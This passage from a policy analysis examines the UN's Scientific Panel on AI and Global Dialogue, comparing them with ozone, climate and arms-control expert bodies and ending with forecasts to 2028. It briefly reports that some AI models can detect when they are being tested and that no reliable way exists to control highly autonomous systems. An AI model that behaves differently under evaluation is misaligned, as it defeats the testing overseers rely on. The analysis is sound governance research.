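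The panel started work despite the American objection, and two of its members, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, are American. On 3 March the members elected Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines as co-chairs. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. Bengio is a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in his field, and Ressa is a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

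### Interests and decisions

Candidates had to disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep doing so. The resolution does not require the UN to publish these disclosures, and it creates no committee to judge them. Four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* by Oweke, who once negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries.

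Tucker, Dignum and three colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden argue in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026) that the panel's conflict-of-interest rules are too weak. They point out that the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) keeps them confidential but has a standing committee review them. The AI panel has named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation) but not the amounts or conditions. The researchers stress that none of this is evidence of capture. Dignum sat on the earlier advisory body that proposed the panel, so the criticism does not come from an opponent of the idea.

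The resolution also contains no rule for adopting a report. Oweke recalls that governments could not agree on detailed procedures and settled for a vague text. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say in how the panel is run and more influence over its membership, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The 40 members therefore have to write their own procedures. When the Assembly appointed them, Britain urged them to agree on how to handle differences of opinion and to publish their approach. In July, Tucker and colleagues were still asking for a published method, including a threshold for consensus.

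Governments have much more control over the IPCC than over the AI panel. They approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, and each cycle of reports takes six or seven years. No government approves the AI panel's report, and UN staff are not allowed to review its findings. A state can complain about a sentence in the report but cannot remove it, unlike in the autonomous weapons group, where Russia and the United States could.

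### The preliminary report

The panel published its first assessment on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the Assembly appointed it. According to a United Nations transcript made by speech recognition, Ressa told reporters that the members wrote it in about a month and a half, using figures up to May. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

The UN panel's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) argues that AI is improving faster than anyone can measure or govern it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions written to be hard for AI, the best score rose from 8 to 45 percent in 16 months. Meanwhile, testing has become harder. Developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, and some models can detect when they are being tested. The panel also warns that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly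 autonomous systems.

The members call the result an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence before they act, but they may be too late by the time they have it. Much of the rest concerns who holds the technology. The United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15 percent. 118 countries, most of them poorer, take no part in the main talks on governing AI. The members count more than 40 kinds of governance instrument, from laws to company codes, and find little evidence about how well any of them work.

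The members also give substantial attention to AI's benefits. AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease. The screening prevented blindness because clinics were already there to treat the patients it identified, and the members conclude that access to AI is not enough without such institutions.

The co-chairs refused to go further than this. When a reporter asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to check new models before release, Bengio replied that recommendations were not its role and would politicise its work, citing the "political wrangling" over the IPCC's summaries. The members have still come close to giving advice. They call a UN platform for talks among developers, governments and scientists "one promising option", and they say the "most urgent governance shift required" is to regulate the systems that spread content instead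 of policing individual posts.

### How the panel handles disagreement

The panel describes its mandate as documenting scientific consensus and disagreements. Its report carries a disclaimer that the text represents "a broad consensus among its members" and that no member has to endorse every point. Ressa described it slightly differently, as "the minimum we all agree on". She said the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation, which pulled the group towards the centre.

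The text does include disagreements among researchers. The members cite a study that found employment of young Americans in occupations exposed to AI down by roughly 15 percent relative to other workers, as well as Danish data showing almost no effect. They attribute the difference to national institutions. They explain that growth forecasts diverge because economists make different assumptions about how fast firms will adopt AI and what new work it will create. On elections, they report that experts dispute whether AI-enabled interference explains some recent cases. They also list seven subjects on which they cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including the risk that AI helps terrorists make biological weapons.

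At a meeting in February 2026, diplomats and experts had recommended much the same approach, asking the panel to make disagreements explicit and explain the assumptions behind them, according to the United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026). The treatment of economic forecasts does this well. But readers cannot tell which questions divided the 40 members themselves, how many were on each side, or what they dropped to reach agreement. Tucker and colleagues call the outcome a "smoothed broad consensus". They also ask why the panel gave so much prominence to catastrophic risk, a research interest of some of its best-known members, without explaining how it ranked its subjects.

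### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is an annual meeting of governments, companies, scientists and campaigners that lasts up to two days. The scientific panel presents its report there. The two co-chairs, in 2026 the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, write a summary of the meeting on their own responsibility, and the Dialogue does not adopt a negotiated outcome.

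The first session of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6–7 July. Delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants attended, according to the co-chairs' summary as reported in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, though other organisations' participant counts range from 2,200 to over 4,200. The recurring themes were help for countries that lack computing power and skills, human rights, the protection of children, and international cooperation.

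In more than 1,500 written submissions made before the session, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Capacity-building is the UN's term for helping countries to develop, use and regulate AI themselves.

The United States attended the Dialogue it had objected to, but at working level. Katie Strickland, a White House science adviser, spoke in favour of AI adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. The EU was more supportive of the panel and stressed the need for a credible, independent scientific baseline.

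China had supported the panel from the start. When the Assembly appointed the members, China's delegate asked them to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) praised the panel's report for its attention to poorer countries and its credit to Chinese open models, though this is an academic view, not the government's. China is also building its own institution. Ten days after the Dialogue, it opened a conference in Shanghai where 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization.

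At a private forum that Tanner and colleagues summarise, several participants saw the session as the first real chance for poorer countries to shape AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract.

### Before New York in May 2027

The next session is in New York in May 2027. Before then, the panel plans briefs on the environment, child safety and how well governance instruments work. The resolution also requires the co-chairs of the second Dialogue to hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings" about priorities for governing AI internationally, which is a harder job than their predecessors had. This is the only part of the design that requires governments to agree on a text about AI.

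Those understandings will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which governments first promised to create the panel and the Dialogue. The review will take place during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when states may also decide whether to continue both bodies on their present terms. The panel's members serve until February 2029, but the Assembly has so far scheduled only one more Dialogue.

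### Related bodies

Both bodies began as proposals from the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, 39 experts whom Guterres appointed in October 2023. Unlike the present panel, the advisory body was asked to recommend policy. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, appeared in September 2024, and governments wrote its proposals for a scientific panel and a policy dialogue into the Compact that month. Its other proposals have advanced less. They were an exchange on technical standards, a network for capacity-building, a global fund, a framework for training data and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. The fund was still a proposal when the panel mentioned it in July 2026, and the UN's existing digital office covers much more than AI.

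The International AI Safety Report is produced outside the UN and has a narrower subject, the risks of the most advanced systems. Thirty countries agreed to it at a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, and Britain commissioned Bengio to chair it, so he has led both assessments. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025. The UN panel repeatedly cites the 2026 edition, including for the evidence dilemma, so the two reports do not independently confirm each other.

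Independent experts write the Safety Report, and an international advisory panel comments on it. The report does have a rule for disputes. The chair seeks consensus in the panel and, under the UK government's published procedures, makes the final decision if there is none.

Military AI has a separate track in the General Assembly because resolution 79/325 excludes it. The Netherlands and South Korea led the Assembly's first resolution on the subject, adopted in December 2024, which asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. A year later the Assembly arranged informal exchanges in Geneva for 2026, open to all member states, where delegations can compare positions but have no mandate to negotiate rules. Autonomous weapons remain with the CCW group.

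### Beside the older groups

| Body | Who sits | Who appoints | What it produces | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber and space GGEs | Officials from 15 to 25 states | Secretary-General picks states, which name experts | Recommendations to states | Every expert |
| Open working groups | Any member state | Each government | Recommendations to states | Every state taking part |
| Autonomous weapons group | All CCW parties | Each government | Elements of an instrument | Every party |
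| Advisory body, 2023–2024 | 39 experts in a personal capacity | Secretary-General | Policy proposals | Its members |
| Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts in a personal capacity | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Yearly assessment without recommendations | Its members, by "broad consensus" |
| Global Dialogue | All states, with companies, scientists and campaigners | Each government or organisation | Co-chairs' summary | Nobody, except on the 2027 common understandings |
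| International AI Safety Report | Independent writers and an international advisory panel | Britain commissioned the chair | Assessment of advanced AI | The chair decides if advisers disagree |
| Military AI exchanges | Any member state | Each government | Discussion | Nobody |

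## What the record predicts for AI expert bodies

The Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence and does not negotiate for governments, so the cyber, space and autonomous weapons groups are an imperfect guide to it. The ozone panels and the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, whose experts advise the governments that belong to a treaty, are closer precedents. The security groups are a better guide to what governments will do with the Panel's advice. Governments are due to seek "common understandings" on AI around the Dialogue of May 2027, much as the open cyber groups had to agree on their reports. The powers that blocked the most ambitious texts also lead in AI.

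### What the ozone panels changed

In 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. At first it required developed countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and foams. Article 6 required governments to review the limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that, and to convene panels of experts at least a year before each review (quoted in a draft report by the UN Environment Programme, UNEP 1989).

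Governments could then act on the advice quickly. An "adjustment" tightens the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers. It binds every party six months after formal notice, under a clause reproduced in the International Environmental Agreements Database's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*. No country has to ratify it. The parties try to reach consensus, but a qualified majority can adopt an adjustment as a last resort.

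Governments have often used the Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure. The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from 1990, 1992, 1995 and 1997, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) mentions more in 1999. *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* (Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara, 2020) reports that by 2009 governments had ended 98 percent of their consumption of the chemicals they had agreed to control. The Ozone Secretariat now puts the figure at 99.5 percent.

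The technology panel provides the best evidence that the panels contributed. In 1979 a Rand Corporation study concluded that the United States could cut its CFC use by at most 25 percent at any price, and a National Academy of Sciences committee put the figure at 50 percent. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* describes how the treaty's technology panel, formed in 1988, produced better estimates. Its organisers recruited engineers from the companies that used the chemicals and assigned them to groups on refrigerants, solvents, foams and aerosols. These groups often reported that companies could cut further and faster than anyone had thought, and their estimates usually proved accurate or a little cautious.

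Companies sent good people because the 1987 limits threatened their business and the groups helped them find substitutes. The organisers also chose members with conflicting commercial interests so they would challenge one another's claims. Where companies thought they could block further controls, they took little part and the reports were weaker. This contrast is more informative than the treaty's overall success because the treaty and its governments were the same in both cases.

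Other explanations for the success of the ozone phase-out are also strong. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* argues that progress on substitutes began long before 1987 and made it easier for governments to act. Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005) describes how leading chemical firms such as DuPont and ICI first opposed binding rules and later supported them. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* (Andresen, Baral and colleagues, 2018) adds that few companies made the chemicals, that the United States pushed for strong rules, and that poorer countries got financial help and ten extra years to comply. It concludes that the design of an advisory body matters but is seldom decisive. The ozone panels probably sped up a phase-out that also had other causes.

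### Why the climate panel changed less

Governments set up the IPCC in 1988, before they had a climate treaty. Its first report, in 1990, may have helped bring about the climate convention of 1992. Impakter's *Why UN Climate Science Must Keep Shaping Global Climate Policy* points out that Britain and France wrote net-zero targets into law soon after the IPCC's 2018 report on limiting warming to 1.5°C. Campaigners and national advisers were also pressing for those targets, however. Global emissions have kept rising since 1992.

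Governments never created a climate procedure like the ozone adjustments. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each government sets its own pledge. According to *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020), negotiators chose this structure partly so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. Governments are therefore not required to make any decision in response to an IPCC report.

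In the early 2000s, Issues in Science and Technology also blamed the way the IPCC studied how to cut emissions. Academics and officials wrote chapters on broad themes, with hardly any engineers from industry, and governments negotiated the summaries line by line. The magazine praised the IPCC's work on atmospheric science but found its findings on cutting emissions too vague to guide policy.

Andresen and colleagues give more weight to the nature of the problem than to the design of the expert body. Fossil fuels affect trade, energy and development everywhere, so cutting them sets powerful interests against one another. The record on biodiversity supports their view, since scientists have long agreed on how serious the losses are and governments still do not follow their advice. Design therefore matters less than politics, but the uneven results within the ozone treaty suggest that it has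 some effect.

Politically, AI looks more like climate change than ozone. Chesterman (2026), who was principal researcher for the UN advisory body that proposed the AI panel, writes in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that AI may be even harder than climate change, because the technology moves fast, experts disagree about the problem, and governments have even less will to coordinate. AI does resemble ozone in one useful respect, because a small number of companies make the most advanced systems.

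### When experts have influence

Haas's (1992) introduction to a journal issue on experts and diplomacy gives the standard account of how specialists shape what governments want. He calls an influential network of specialists an "epistemic community". Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim.

Such a network gains influence when officials face a technical problem and do not know where their country's interest lies. Officials often seek its advice only after a crisis. The experts explain causes and likely consequences, and officials use that explanation to work out their interests. Officials in other countries who have heard the same explanation reach compatible positions. The influence lasts if members of the network take posts in ministries and international organisations. The cases in Haas's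 collection include nuclear arms control as well as ozone and whaling, so the theory extends to security.

Haas also saw limits to expert influence. When experts split into rival camps, politicians tend to decide on political grounds, and even a united network can act only within the limits powerful states allow. Cross (2013) complained in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that the idea had developed little since 1992 and that most researchers had studied single cases involving scientists. Such studies can explain how experts succeeded but cannot show how often experts fail.

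The AI panel does not meet Haas's definition of an epistemic community. Its 40 members come from many fields, they report that economists and election researchers disagree, and their mandate bars them from adopting a common policy aim. Some members belong to narrower networks that share a policy aim, such as researchers who want governments to guard against losing control of AI. Those networks may influence ministries more than the panel does, and the panel gives them a better platform.

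A second theory concerns the advice itself. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, studied water management in the United States, farm research, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries. They found that advice affects decisions only if its users think well enough of it in three ways:

- salience, meaning that it bears on a choice they actually face, in time to help;
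- credibility, meaning that it is scientifically sound and comes from people they trust;
- legitimacy, meaning that the process was fair and took their concerns into account.

A serious lack of any one of the three qualities can make advice ineffective, even if it is strong in the others. For instance, the governments in the biodiversity convention largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment because it addressed questions they were not asking. The qualities can also conflict. Letting officials help choose the questions makes the answers more useful but may make them look political. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), the published article from the same research programme, concludes that science is more likely to be effective when the people managing it strengthen all three qualities at once.

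By this test the AI panel is weakest on salience, because its report goes to a meeting that takes no decisions. Most governments regard the panel as legitimate, but the US government largely does not. Its credibility rests on its members' reputations and would be stronger if the UN published their interests and methods.

### Six forecasts to the end of 2028

The percentages here are judgements based on a small number of cases.

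| Forecast | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Governments use terms or findings from the panel in an agreed UN text on AI | 85% | No agreed text uses them |
| The UN has no working directory of national contacts for AI incidents | 85% | A directory opens and officials answer test messages |
| At least ten governments cite the panel in a law, strategy or official guidance | 75% | Fewer than ten do |
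| Neither the United States nor China gives up or delays an AI system because of the panel's work | 95% | Official records, or officials who took part, show that one did |
| Governments do not open a global treaty on civilian AI for signature at the UN | 97% | They open one |
| The parties to the CCW do not adopt a binding protocol on autonomous weapons | 85% | They adopt one |

The older groups' most dependable product is shared vocabulary. Diplomats still quote the 2015 cyber norms, and the autonomous weapons group's phrase about human judgement survived years of drafting. This record suggests that diplomats will also use the AI panel's terms, and the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact is an obvious place to do so. The main risk to this forecast is that the United States will refuse any mention of a body it voted against. Agreeing on a term would not mean agreeing on what it requires,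 as Türkiye and the Red Cross showed over "control and human judgement".

The forecast on contact points is based on the cyber directory, which experts proposed in 2015 and which opened in 2024. Governments may well recommend something similar for AI by 2028, but to have it working by then they would have to move more than twice as fast as they did for cyber.

The effect on domestic rules is harder to predict because governments can easily cite a report that had little influence on them, and influence is difficult to prove. Paraguay credited the 2013 space report when it joined the Outer Space Treaty, and Ghana and South Korea credited the UN's cyber survey with helping them make policy. Similar countries with few AI rules of their own are the most likely to use the panel's work, whereas the EU had its main AI law before the panel existed. There is perhaps a 30 percent chance that researchers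 will be able to show by 2028 that the panel's work led some government to adopt a rule it would otherwise have rejected. Draft rules that changed after officials read the panel's report would be good evidence.

Nine texts in the record are relevant to restraint: the eight cyber and space reports and the guiding principles on autonomous weapons. None is publicly known to have made a capable state give something up. By a common rule of thumb, an event that has not happened in *n* trials has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of happening in the next one, which here is 1/11, or about 9 percent. The panel's chance is probably lower because its reports make no recommendations.

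The small sample of nine texts also limits how sure anyone can be. If each text had a 28 percent chance of producing visible restraint, all nine would still fail about one time in twenty. The case of blinding lasers is another reason for caution, because the Pentagon cancelled a laser rifle in the same month that governments adopted the ban. Restraint is more likely for uses of AI that no government yet depends on.

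Older expert groups produced finished instruments only when governments had told them to negotiate one, and nobody has told the AI bodies to do so. Even the 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war, the fast case, took about two years from the creation of its expert group. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is binding, but governments negotiated it outside the UN. The autonomous weapons group is closer to a treaty, and the United States accepted a binding protocol in 2003 after opposing one for a year. A similar reversal on autonomous weapons would require Russia to accept limits on weapons it is using.

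### Where AI may not follow the record

The older groups addressed governments, which controlled the missiles, satellites and hackers in question. Chesterman points out that a few private companies decide what advanced AI to build, how quickly, with which safeguards and when to release it. He adds that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory while opposing specific proposals. Because these companies control what they build and release, a panel report could change conduct without any government acting, if they adopted a test or safeguard from it. Satellite operators did something similar with the debris guidelines, mostly where it also protected their business. A few such voluntary steps are quite likely, but the restraint forecast does not cover them.

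Speed is a bigger difficulty. The jump in AI test scores that the panel reported in July took 16 months, less time than the autonomous weapons group has for its next mandate. Cihon and colleagues compare two rounds of trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree on a tariff cut of 26 percent, while in the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on one of 38 percent. They also find that new technologies are hard to regulate centrally when a few states have much more at stake than others, or when companies know much more than governments, and AI meets both conditions.

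The panel's yearly reports and shorter briefs suit a fast-changing technology better than the IPCC's much slower cycle would. *From Launch to Legacy*, on the UN's new panel for chemicals, waste and pollution, argues that long cycles may not suit fast-changing chemical risks either, because the chance to regulate can pass quickly. But annual reports do little to make governments act faster.

A fast-developing technology may also cause an accident, which could overturn the forecasts about restraint and treaties. The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 hastened the 1987 Montreal Protocol. Chesterman argues that major changes to international institutions require a crisis, and noted that alarm over the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model was beginning to change officials' thinking in mid-2026. After a serious AI disaster, the panel would matter more because governments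 would want a trusted explanation immediately, but the few governments with leading AI companies would probably still write the first rules among themselves.

The United States and China have already begun to talk directly about AI. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a dialogue and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue* (2026). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written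 statement from the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

Two governments can trade concessions and threaten each other in ways that a meeting of 163 delegations cannot. The 2015 US-China pledge on commercial hacking, made under threat of sanctions, was followed by a bigger measured change in conduct than any UN cyber norm, at least for two or three years. If both powers accept a specific limit on AI by the end of 2028, there is about an 85 percent chance that it will appear in a bilateral document before it appears in any UN text. The UN could still spread the limit to other states, as the G20 did with the hacking pledge.

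### Whether independence solves the veto problem

Optimists can point out that no government approves the panel's report, so the panel avoids the veto that weakened the security groups. Scientists who serve in a personal capacity can also publish findings that embarrass their own countries.

Governments can ignore what they did not negotiate. In 1982 the whaling commission banned all commercial whaling, although its scientific committee had recommended a more selective approach. George W. Bush accepted the science of climate change but rejected the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding targets for cutting emissions. Donald Trump rejected the IPCC's consensus. Andresen and colleagues think governments need some control over the last stage of an assessment in bitterly contested fields, partly because poorer countries often see "autonomous" science as work done by and for rich ones. They think scientists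 can have more freedom in fields with less conflict, such as ozone. The AI panel is at least as independent as the ozone panels were, but its field is politically closer to climate.

More government control would not have fixed this. Governments control the wording of the IPCC's summaries and still fall short of what the findings imply. The ozone panels worked with little political oversight, and governments usually followed their advice. Those governments had negotiated the treaty and its timetable for reviews, so they had agreed to use the advice before they knew what it would be. Independence protects what the AI panel writes, but to get governments to act on it, the UN would need a similar advance commitment from them.

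### Design choices the record supports

The best-supported choice is to require governments to respond to each assessment by a set date. The ozone treaty did this, unlike the climate convention, though the two problems differ in many other ways. The General Assembly could do it for AI without a treaty, by asking every government to respond in writing to the panel's main findings before the Compact review and to give reasons for any disagreement.

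The ozone working groups and the UN's work on tracing small arms also provide good support for giving expert groups narrow technical questions. An AI group might study how to test models that can tell when they are being tested. It would need engineers from several competing companies and people with no stake in any of them, and the UN would have to publish every member's interests. The ozone case suggests a limit to this approach, because companies sent their best people only when they expected regulation. The prospect of rules in a large market such as the EU could be enough, even without UN regulation.

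Independent measurement would also help AI expert bodies. Air-sampling stations revealed that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical banned under the Montreal Protocol, rose by about 30 percent in the early to mid-2010s. Solomon and colleagues say only new production in violation of the treaty could explain the rise. The treaty's official system might have missed it because governments report their own compliance.

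AI has no equivalent of an air sample, and the nearest substitute would be government testing institutes with guaranteed access. But measurement alone does not produce enforcement. In 2025 the ozone panels still could not explain 9.6 to 13.3 kilotonnes of HFC-23 emissions, a powerful greenhouse gas. A year later, governments only encouraged one another to share data voluntarily and asked for more analysis.

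Governments should also help choose the panel's questions but leave the answers to its members. The fate of the Global Biodiversity Assessment supports involving governments in the questions, and the ozone panels support leaving the answers to members. Diplomats and officials who met in February 2026 also recommended a small, empowered writing team and clear procedures for handling comments, according to the United Nations Foundation. They based this on experience with other panels and did not test it. Recording its members' disagreements openly would probably help the AI panel too. In 2009 leaked emails suggested that climate scientists had tried to sideline their critics, which deepened sceptics' distrust of the IPCC. According to Andresen and colleagues, that episode and an error about Himalayan glaciers led the IPCC to change its procedures, and its 2013 report caused no major controversy.

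The last choice costs the most. In November 2026 the parties to the ozone treaty agreed on US$695 million for 2027–2029, including $360 million in new money, for the fund that helps poorer countries meet their obligations. Andresen and colleagues count this fund among the reasons the treaty worked. A fund for AI is still a proposal, although governments ranked help with AI skills and computing first in their submissions to the Geneva Dialogue.
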